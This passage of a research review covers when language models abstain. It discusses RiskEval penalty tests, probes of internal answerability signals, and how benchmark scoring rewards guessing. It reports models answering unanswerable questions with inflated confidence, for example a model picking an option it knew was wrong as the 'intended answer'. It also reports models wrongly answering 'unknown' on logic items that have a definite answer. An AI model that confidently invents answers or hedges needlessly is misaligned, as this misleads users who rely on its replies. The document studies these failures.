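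Ablation complicates this account. Removing the "commitment-promoting" parts turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. It also reduced the AUC by 0.17, while removing random parts reduced it by 0.07. The gating method selects parts by how differently they act on answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of whether they promote answering or abstaining. These parts therefore seem to help the model distinguish the two kinds of question rather than only promoting answers.

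Amplifying the parts by up to three times had the expected effects. The table adds sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from the average error rates. A false commitment here is an answer to an unanswerable question.

| | False abstentions | False commitments | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 32.0% | 29.6% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| "Commitment" parts amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
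| "Abstention" parts amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% | 1.1 | −0.3 |

The unmodified models had almost no overall bias towards answering. Their main problem was low sensitivity. Amplification didn't improve sensitivity and only reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

The researchers also trained a small classifier on the outputs of the circuit's parts, and its results are better evidence that models fail to use what they represent. It was right about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margin, and it reduced false abstentions to 12.7%. A classifier trained on the same number of random parts did no better than the margin. The circuit therefore contains information about answerability that the model loses when it combines the parts' outputs into a reply. The circuit classifier had learned from labelled examples of the same three kinds of question,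 which probably helped. On two unfamiliar datasets, its advantage averaged 6.9 points.

### Reasoning models that notice the gap

A reasoning model has more opportunity to detect missing information, and it writes down some of its intermediate conclusions. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models often identified a missing premise early but were slow to settle on that judgment. Their responses were two to four times as long as their responses to well-defined questions. Models not trained for reasoning gave shorter responses and identified the missing premise quickly.

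Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models on maths problems with missing or contradictory information. One problem required evaluating an expression that contained an undefined operation. The researchers instructed the models to answer "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so on 16.9% of the unanswerable problems in the test set, the lowest rate, and Qwen3-14B on 54.2%, the highest. Otherwise, the models mostly invented the missing details or reasoned until they reached the length limit.

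The researchers interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of space, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave the correct reason. This second test is weak evidence of recognition, because the model can learn from the request that the problem can't be solved. The first test is better evidence, but a model interrupted halfway through a solvable problem might also say "I don't know" because it hasn't finished.

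By the end of the reasoning, probes could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy in most of the models. But that figure combines the problems on which the models abstained with those on which they failed, so it doesn't show how well the probes did on the failures alone.

When the probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues then inserted a warning that information might be missing and told the model to stop if its reasoning depended on the missing information. Abstention by R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one point. The probe was therefore accurate enough to be useful. But the warning supplied a conclusion that the model might not have reached itself, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model abstained because it had detected the gap.

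### Recognition or reply

Models may also apply a rule in one setting and break it in another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often wrote proofs with invalid steps that they rejected when asked about them in isolation. The models could recognise these errors but either missed them or didn't act on them while writing the proof.

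In other cases, models fail to recognise the flaw. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade maths solutions that had correct answers but flawed reasoning. One problem asked how many trucks there are among 60 vehicles if there are twice as many cars as trucks. The solution justified its answer of 20 with invented principles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that it didn't contain. Claude Fable 5 did best on the flawed solutions, grading 83.4% of them correctly, while GPT-5 graded 51.6% correctly. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself.

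In four open models with the same weakness, probes showed that the activations didn't reliably mark these solutions as invalid. Replacing the activations for the correct final answer with those for a wrong one changed many of the verdicts. This is causal evidence that a correct answer can make the model miss bad reasoning, much as a believable conclusion can make an invalid syllogism look valid. However, some of the flaws were missing steps, which a lenient grader might reasonably excuse. People also did little better than chance on those.

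These studies support different diagnoses. On short conditional arguments, small models compute validity and use it. On unanswerable questions, models have an internal signal that they partly fail to use, but the signal also seems to be weaker in the cases they get wrong. When the conclusion is true or believable, the signal itself can be wrong.

To find out where the error arises in affirming the consequent, researchers would need items that a model gets wrong, such as disguised or multi-step versions of the fallacy. They could train a probe to distinguish true, false and undetermined conclusions on items that the model answers correctly, then apply it to the errors. If the probe gives "undetermined" for most of the fallacies that the model accepted, the model probably represents the conclusion correctly but fails to use that representation in its answer. If the probe gives "true", the model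 probably never represented the conclusion as undetermined. The same probe could show whether a model that wrongly answers "unknown" had represented the conclusion as true or false. Researchers could then use steering to test whether strengthening the "undetermined" signal corrects the errors without adding false abstentions on determinate items. If correct and incorrect "unknown" answers both increase, the intervention has only made the model more likely to answer "unknown".

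## Testing whether abstention follows confidence and the cost of error

A model that abstains because it is unsure should abstain more often when its confidence is lower or the penalty for an error is larger. If it abstains by a default learned in training, neither factor changes how often it does so. A tester can distinguish the two cases by changing the penalty while keeping the questions and the rest of the prompt the same.

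Suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in its answers to 100 questions, 80% in its answers to another 100, and 95% in its answers to 100 more. It gets one point for a correct answer, loses λ points for an error, and gets nothing for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's confidence exceeds the answer threshold, λ/(1+λ). The table compares this model with one that always abstains on 30% of questions.

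| Error penalty (λ) | Answer threshold | Abstentions, calibrated model | Abstentions, habitual model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 75% | 100 | 90 |
| 9 | 90% | 200 | 90 |
| 99 | 99% | 300 | 90 |

A test should check which questions a model declines as well as how many, because a model could abstain more under a heavy penalty but choose the questions at random. A calibrated model first declines the questions it is least confident about. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) adds a check that doesn't require knowing the model's confidence. If that confidence stays fixed, a model that declines a question at one threshold should never answer it at a higher one.

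### How RiskEval works

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval that varies the penalty in this way:

1. The researchers choose a penalty between 0.1 and 100 and state it in the prompt, along with the points for a correct answer and for "ABSTAIN".
2. The model answers or abstains, and states its confidence as a number.
3. One further model call extracts the decision, the answer and the confidence from the reply. Another compares the answer with the correct one.
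4. The researchers calculate the answer threshold, which they never show to the model, and work out what the model should have done given its stated confidence.
5. They repeat the test with other penalties, changing only that number in the prompt.

The penalties correspond to thresholds from 9% to 99%. The researchers tested ten models on very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), and school maths problems (GSM8K).

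They score a decision by its regret, the average number of points lost by not taking the better option. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question with a stated confidence of 0.8 when the penalty λ is 10. The threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the model should have abstained. Answering earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so the regret is 1.2 points. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a normalised regret of 0.11, which is also the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold.

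If the penalty is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and answering earns 0.6 points on average. Answering is now the right decision and has no regret, while abstaining would have a regret of 0.6, or 0.3 when normalised. Policy consistency is the share of items on which the model makes the right decision given its stated confidence.

### Abstention barely changes with the penalty

As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost every question, and their average stated confidence hardly changed. The table shows results for three models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ. For the last column, the researchers applied the answer threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer.

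| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Score, model's own decisions | Score, threshold imposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.16 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.17 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Imposing the threshold raised the scores of all ten models on HLE, but they all stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The models' stated confidence was therefore too inflated to identify answers worth giving at these penalties, and the scores rose because the models gave fewer answers. GPT-5-mini's confidence differed from its accuracy by 58 percentage points on average.

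The imposed threshold helped more where confidence was better calibrated. On the science questions, GPT-5-mini's average gap was only 9 points, and the threshold raised its score from 0.25 to 0.32 across all penalties. On the school maths problems, GPT-5-nano was underconfident, so the threshold discarded correct answers and slightly lowered its score.

Policy consistency and regret also depend on stated confidence, so a model can do well on both by claiming to be certain. On the maths problems, Gemma 3n's stated confidence averaged 99.8%, and it was consistent on 98% of items at high penalties. It still scored below zero because about 15% of its answers were wrong.

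A model's stated confidence may also differ from the confidence it acts on, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This could explain some of the inconsistent decisions, but it does not explain the flat abstention rate well. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers nearly every HLE question would have to be acting on a confidence above 99% for nearly all of them.

The prompt may have encouraged answering, since it described the model as a "careful expert test-taker" and told it to provide its "best answer". The researchers also tried telling the model to use its confidence to decide and to abstain if it wasn't confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the prompt still asked for a best answer.

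Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same pattern with 11 models on maths, medical and science questions. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model with that error rate loses at least 9 points per question on average.

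### Evidence that models do use confidence

Other experiments have found that abstention does follow confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave models four-option factual questions and measured confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to the options. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. When its earlier confidence was 10 percentage points higher, GPT-4o was about 12 points less likely to abstain. The difficulty of the question added little to predicting whether it would abstain.

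The researchers also steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions. Its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. This is causal evidence that confidence affects abstention, but part of the effect may come from how they defined confidence. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction probably also represents a readiness to abstain.

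In the last phase, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as this threshold rose, but too often for its confidence. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

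These results don't contradict RiskEval, because following a stated threshold is easier than deriving one from a penalty. The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention among the numbered options and, in the second phase, told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Their findings add to the doubts about stated confidence, the only kind RiskEval measured. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with confidence derived from probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4), yet each helped to predict abstention.

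### Wording has more effect than the stakes

Moon tested the effects of wording and confidence threshold separately by asking 12 versions of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 500 short factual questions. Each prompt included a scoring rule and the confidence needed to answer, and half also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the models' average abstention rates.

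| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which is equivalent to raising the error penalty from 1 to 9, had almost no effect on abstention when the prompt included the line and slightly reduced it when the prompt didn't. Including the line changed abstention by about 70 points, while raising the threshold changed it by at most 5 or 6, in the wrong direction. Without the line, some models also failed the consistency check. On up to 40% of questions, no fixed level of confidence could justify a model's decisions.

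The flat abstention rate of about 92% is less clearly irrational. A model that believed nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being correct would be right to abstain at all three thresholds. But that belief would be too pessimistic, because when Moon recalibrated the models' confidence using the correct answers and used an external 50% threshold to decide when they should answer, they answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. This advantage was clear only at the 50% threshold, and it disappeared when Moon recalibrated on one set of questions and tested on a harder one.

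Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they didn't have to estimate this themselves, but most still barely responded to the threshold. Qwen3-14B did respond in this test. When it had to judge its own answers, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only about three percentage points, which suggests that comparing a probability with the threshold was not its only difficulty.

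Results from small open models may understate what larger models can do. In a case study by Kalai and colleagues that Moon describes, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, they still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Models seem to respond more readily to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered GPT-5 mini one point for a correct answer and 0.4 for abstaining, and deducted one point for an error. With these payoffs, the model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. After each abstention, they asked for a best guess to see whether it would have been wrong. The model had abstained on 48.1% of the questions it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points raises the confidence threshold to 99.4%, but the model then abstained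 on only 47.4% of such questions.

When the researchers instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, GPT-5 mini abstained on 77.6% of these questions. The model did not maximise its score, although its abstention rate looks like sensitivity to payoffs. A correct answer earned only one point, so abstaining on every question would have scored highest, but the model still gave about two-thirds of the answers it could get right.

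### Questions with no correct option

In the experiments above, a model that answered may have been confident but mistaken. Kim and Jung remove much of this ambiguity by limiting their main analysis to maths questions that the model could solve before they deleted the correct option. They first gave each model all 1,118 questions three times with the correct option in place. They then deleted it, offered four points for a correct answer, deducted one for an error, and told the model to abstain if no option was correct.

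GPT-5 chose an invalid option on 10.2% of the questions it had solved all three times, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.4% of its own. In one example, GPT-5-mini correctly calculated the sum of a series as about 1.582, then picked 1.618 because it was the closest option. In another, it correctly worked out that the answer was 3, noted that 3 wasn't listed, and decided that "the intended answer must be 6", so it picked 6, the solution to a related problem.

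Changing the penalty made little difference, while changing the instruction made a large one. The table shows how often two of the models chose an invalid option on questions they had reliably solved.

| Penalty | Instruction | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Abstain if no option is correct | 13.1% | 10.2% |
| 1 | Abstain if no option is correct | 12.8% | 9.1% |
| 2 | Abstain if no option is correct | 13.2% | 9.9% |
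| 1 | Abstain if unsure | 21.5% | 32.5% |
| 1 | Maximise the expected score | 23.5% | 31.2% |

The results under these penalties are only weak evidence that the models ignored the stakes. With four points for a correct answer, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. A model that gives an option a 40% chance of being the intended answer should therefore choose it under all three penalties. The effect of the instruction is more informative. Telling Gemini to abstain if unsure worked no better than asking it to maximise its score, perhaps because it had high confidence in its calculation, which was correct. It needed to be told that the list of options might be wrong.

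### Why models abstain too little here and too much on logic items

Many models almost never abstained in the experiments with penalties, but the models in Ling and colleagues' study wrongly abstained on about a third of the logic items that had a definite answer.

Ling and colleagues found more abstention on true/false questions than on questions with four options. The value of a guess doesn't explain this difference. A blind guess is right half the time between "true" and "false" but only a quarter of the time among four options, so a calibrated model that doesn't know the answer should abstain more readily when there are four.

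In Kim and Jung's tests, GPT-5-mini abstained less when the list of options was shorter, which counts against the idea that a short list makes an extra option more attractive. They repeated their test on four-option questions from several subjects, leaving three options after the deletion. GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% on the maths questions, where nine options remained. However, the subjects also differed, and a missing number may be easier for a model to detect than the lack of a description that quite fits.

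Answer labels have little effect on abstention, as seen with the relabelled logic items. The wording of the instructions has a much larger effect, but it varies by model. Zong and colleagues found that when a prompt asked models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of factual questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

The best explanation is that models' answers depend on how they interpret the task. On the logic items, "undetermined" was an ordinary result. A multiple-choice exam normally has one correct option, so a model whose answer isn't listed may choose the option it infers the examiner intended, as GPT-5-mini did when it chose 6.

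If this account is right, telling a model what kinds of answer are possible will change its behaviour more than changing the stakes. Kim and Jung confirmed this for questions with no correct option. The equivalent test for logic items would keep "unknown" as an answer but tell the model that the statements always settle the question. Ling and colleagues ran a similar test in which they told models that an item could be "reasoned out", but they also removed "unknown" from the answers.

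### The missing experiment

None of these penalty tests used conditional inferences, and the models in RiskEval all date from 2025. No published study appears to have varied the error penalty on matched valid and invalid arguments. The closest study is by Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained versions of a small model with different penalties on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The versions trained with a penalty learned to abstain, mostly on the harder puzzles. But each puzzle has a definite solution, so "I don't know" is never the correct answer.

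A suitable experiment would start with matched pairs like the lamp-and-door items, using all four conditional forms. Current models rarely fail the short versions, so the tester would need to embed the items in longer arguments until accuracy fell to between about 60% and 90%. Without uncertainty about the answers, abstaining would have little benefit even for a perfectly calibrated model.

The prompt should offer four answers, "true", "false", "unknown" and "pass", so that the tester can tell a verdict about the argument from an abstention. "Unknown" would mean that the statements don't settle the question. Like "true" and "false", it would earn one point if correct and lose λ points if wrong. "Pass" would be the abstention and would score zero.

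Each item would appear in separate conversations with penalties of 1, 3, 9 and 99 and otherwise identical wording. The tester would measure confidence beforehand, without mentioning a penalty, both by asking for it and by checking how often repeated runs give the same answer. The possible explanations then predict different results as the penalty rises:

| Explanation | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
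| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated abstention | "Pass" increases, starting with the least confident answers | The same |
| "Unknown" serves as a way to abstain | "Unknown" increases, and so do false abstentions | "Unknown" increases, and accuracy seems to improve |
| Trained default | No change in "unknown" or "pass" | No change in "unknown" or "pass" |

Another version of the prompt should replace the penalty with the equivalent threshold, such as "answer only if you are more than 90% sure" for a nine-point penalty. If the model responds to the threshold but not the penalty, it can act on its confidence but doesn't work out the threshold from the penalty. If it responds to neither, the tester should compare "pass" rates for high-confidence and low-confidence items at a single penalty. A difference would mean that the model's abstentions reflect its uncertainty, even though they don't change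 with the penalty.

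## Choosing a scoring rule for abstention

Each penalty in that experiment represents how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A tester can use the penalty to calculate how confident a model should be before it answers.

### Deriving the answer threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

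p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when p − λ(1 − p) > 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, p*. Moon credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in a 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The table shows the threshold for four penalties and the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

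| Error penalty (λ) | Answer threshold (p*) | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. A tester who copies the penalty of 2 would set a threshold of 67%.

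Other papers express the same rule with different point values. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a correct answer, −τ for an error and 0 for an abstention. With τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 gives a penalty of about 5.7 on the scale above, and the threshold is 85% on either scale. In a third version, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0, so the threshold is t.

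The choice of scale matters when a tester averages results over several thresholds. With one point for each correct answer and a penalty of 99, one error cancels 99 correct answers, so results at the threshold with the highest penalty dominate the average. The other two scales deduct at most one point for an error, but the most a good model can gain over always abstaining shrinks as the threshold rises.

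### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the score with λ = 0, which makes the threshold zero, so any answer with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest scores 60. If it instead guesses at random on the other 40, each with four options, it averages a score of 70 and 30 errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of their argument, reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer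 reverses the order.

Their argument has two parts. The first explains why pretraining leads base models to hallucinate, that is, to state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by counting those it gives a high enough probability as valid. When nothing in the training data distinguishes true statements from false ones, this classifier must often be wrong. The researchers prove that a well-calibrated base model's rate of false statements is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

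This result has limited bearing on invalid inferences. Unlike an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, whether a conclusion follows is a regularity that models can learn, as small models' near-perfect scores on short conditionals show.

The second part, about what happens after pretraining, does apply to logic tests. Developers can reduce hallucinations, but they choose between models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks treat an abstention as an error. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

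They propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question itself, much as India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT told candidates how many marks a wrong answer would lose. To show the effect on incentives, they gave SimpleQA to four models and tested a safeguard. The model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. Each pair of scores in the table shows the result without the safeguard, then with it.

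| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

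A developer would reject the safeguard if judging by accuracy alone but adopt it if counting errors. Most of that difference comes from the penalty itself, since the safeguard already helps in the second column, where the models were not told about a penalty. In the third column, the rule was never to abstain, so the safeguard produced its small gains by having the models pick the better of the two answers instead of declining.

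### Replies to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, deny that incentives cause models to answer when they should abstain. They argue that a transformer, the design behind current language models, only continues patterns of text and has no representation of what it knows, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. They propose an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces an abstention when a claim fails the check. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

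The premise about knowledge is too strong. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model abstained by steering its internal signal of confidence, which should be impossible if the model has no such signal. Ackermann and Emanuilov also describe a model's "I don't know" as one more learned pattern, but for scoring, it only matters that the pattern appears on the right questions. They accept that incentives may make guesses rarer, so the remaining dispute is about whether errors can be eliminated. Kalai and colleagues answer that errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. An external checker does not replace better scoring, because a system that abstains whenever its checker flags an answer also scores lower on accuracy than one that guesses.

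GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions with no stated penalty, so its developer had evidently trained it to abstain even though leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Such scoring lowers the scores of models that abstain, but it does not prevent developers from training them to do so. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a penalty, so questions without a rubric are closer to everyday use. Stating a penalty also does not guarantee that a model will act on it, as the RiskEval results showed.

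### "Unknown" as a verdict and as an abstention

"Unknown" is often the correct answer on a test of invalid inferences, so a scorer who treats it as an abstention, like "I don't know" on SimpleQA, where that is never the correct answer, will misgrade it. The four-answer format proposed above prevents this because the scorer checks the answer key first. "Unknown" earns 1 point or loses λ like any other verdict, and only "pass", meaning "I cannot decide", counts as an abstention.

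| Response | Key: true | Key: false | Key: unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "True" | 1 | −λ | −λ |
| "False" | −λ | 1 | −λ |
| "Unknown" | −λ | −λ | 1 |
| "Pass" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a set of 50 determinate and 50 undetermined items, a program that always answers "unknown" gets 50 right and 50 wrong. If each wrong answer carries a penalty of λ, the program scores 50 − 50λ, which is 50 with no penalty, 0 with a penalty of 1, −100 with a penalty of 3 and −400 with a penalty of 9.

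A scorer who treats every "unknown" as an abstention gives the program 0 points whatever the penalty, but also gives no credit for recognising an invalid inference. A scorer who credits "unknown" when it matches the key and counts it as an abstention when it doesn't gives the program 50 points at every penalty, because "unknown" never loses points.

The next table compares five ways of answering the 100 items when the penalty is 3. The careful model gets 40 undetermined and 40 determinate items right and abstains on the other 20. The hedging model gets all 50 undetermined items and 30 determinate ones right, but answers "unknown" on the remaining 20.

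| | Key first, "pass" separate | Every "unknown" an abstention | Lenient rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Careful | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Hedging | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Always "pass" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "unknown" | −100 | 0 | 50 |

Only in the first column do the scores of the careful model and the hedging model differ by the penalty for the 20 false verdicts. The lenient rule ranks the two models equally.

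The difference is large at the rates real models have shown. In Ling and colleagues' tests, three small models answered "unknown" on 85.1% of open items and 34.5% of determinate ones, and correctly answered "true" or "false" on about 59% of the determinate ones. On a set of 50 of each, that is about 72 correct answers and 28 wrong ones. With a penalty of 3, the models score about −11 if the key comes first and about 41 under the lenient rule. The models had no "pass" option, so some of their wrong verdicts may have been attempts to abstain. A test that offered both "unknown" and "pass" could measure how many were.

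The same threshold now applies to the verdict. Suppose a model assigns a 55% probability to the premises leaving the conclusion open, 40% to their proving it and 5% to their refuting it. With a penalty of 1, "unknown" has an expected score of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the model should give that verdict. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, so the model should pass.

The penalty needed to deter blind "unknown" answers depends on the mix of items. If a share u of the items is undetermined, always answering "unknown" earns u − λ(1 − u) points per item, which is positive when u is above λ/(1 + λ). On a set where 90% of the items are undetermined, the penalty must exceed 9 before always answering "unknown" scores worse than passing on every item. Accuracy scoring, which has no penalty, rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues say, but the best blind guess is "unknown"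 whenever that is the most common label.

### Reporting scores across thresholds

No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong answer does far more harm in medicine or law than in a quiz. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026), Ravikumar therefore proposes that leaderboards publish each model's score at a range of thresholds. They would treat correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as separate outcomes, and report the abstention rate beside every score. They would also report results by question type and difficulty, and a measure of whether the model's stated confidence can be trusted.

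A range of thresholds covers every possible choice of points. Whatever a test awards for a correct answer (C), an abstention (A) and a wrong answer (W), the ranking at a given operating point depends only on

p* = (A − W) / (C − W)

provided that a correct answer earns the most and an error no more than an abstention. With C = 1, A = 0 and W = −λ, this is the threshold derived above.

Ravikumar illustrates the method with SimpleQA results from 2024. The models are old and answered without being told of any penalty, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about current systems. Scores are points per 100 questions. The column for a penalty of 0.5 is not in Ravikumar's table but is calculated from the same counts.

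| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 18.7 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 7.8 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 10.9 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −4.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o is second on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 it falls behind Claude 3 Sonnet, which tried only a quarter of the questions. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet has the best score of any model, although only 23% of the answers it gave were correct. To see why, write coverage for the share of questions a model answers and accuracy for the share of those answers that are correct. The score per question is then

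(1 + λ) × coverage × (accuracy − p*)

If accuracy is below the threshold, the last factor is negative, and a model scores better by answering less. Rankings among negative scores therefore mainly reflect how rarely each model answered. The last column shows that none of these models was reliable enough to consult at that penalty for wrong answers.

Ravikumar distinguishes questions that nobody could answer in the circumstances, such as what time it is without a clock, from questions that a particular model can't answer. A tester can mark the first kind in advance, but the second differs from model to model. Undetermined inferences can also be marked in advance, because a truth table shows that the premises leave the conclusion open.

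### Checking stated confidence with a proper scoring rule

A model that abstains below 75% confidence is useful only if its 75% means something. A proper scoring rule checks this. Under such a rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really assigns to being correct. The Brier score is the most familiar example. It charges (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being correct is p, the expected charge is

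p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence c, and the first is zero only when c = p. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 70%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.30 at 100%.

Some scores that use confidence lack this property. *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about what is visible in an image, awards a correct answer its stated confidence, a wrong answer nothing and an abstention 0.25. The rule is meant to stop wrong answers given with low confidence from scoring well, but it rewards overstating confidence, because the expected score for answering is p × c, where p is the chance of being right and c is the stated confidence. A model with a 40% chance of being right averages 0.16 if it reports 40% confidence, so it should abstain, but it averages 0.40 if it reports 100%, so it scores better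 by answering.

Proper scores are closely related to the threshold scores above. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence c exceeds a threshold t, earning 1 − t if correct and −t if wrong. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is c − c²/2 for a correct answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. Both cases fit one formula:

average score = ½ [y − (c − y)²]

This equals half the result of subtracting the Brier penalty from a score that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. Moon cites the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores in this way, up to scaling and a term that depends only on whether the answer is correct.

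That extra term matters because a model can state its confidence accurately and still give bad answers. A model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a Brier penalty of zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same criticism of calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This model's calibration error is also zero, while a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the worst possible error.

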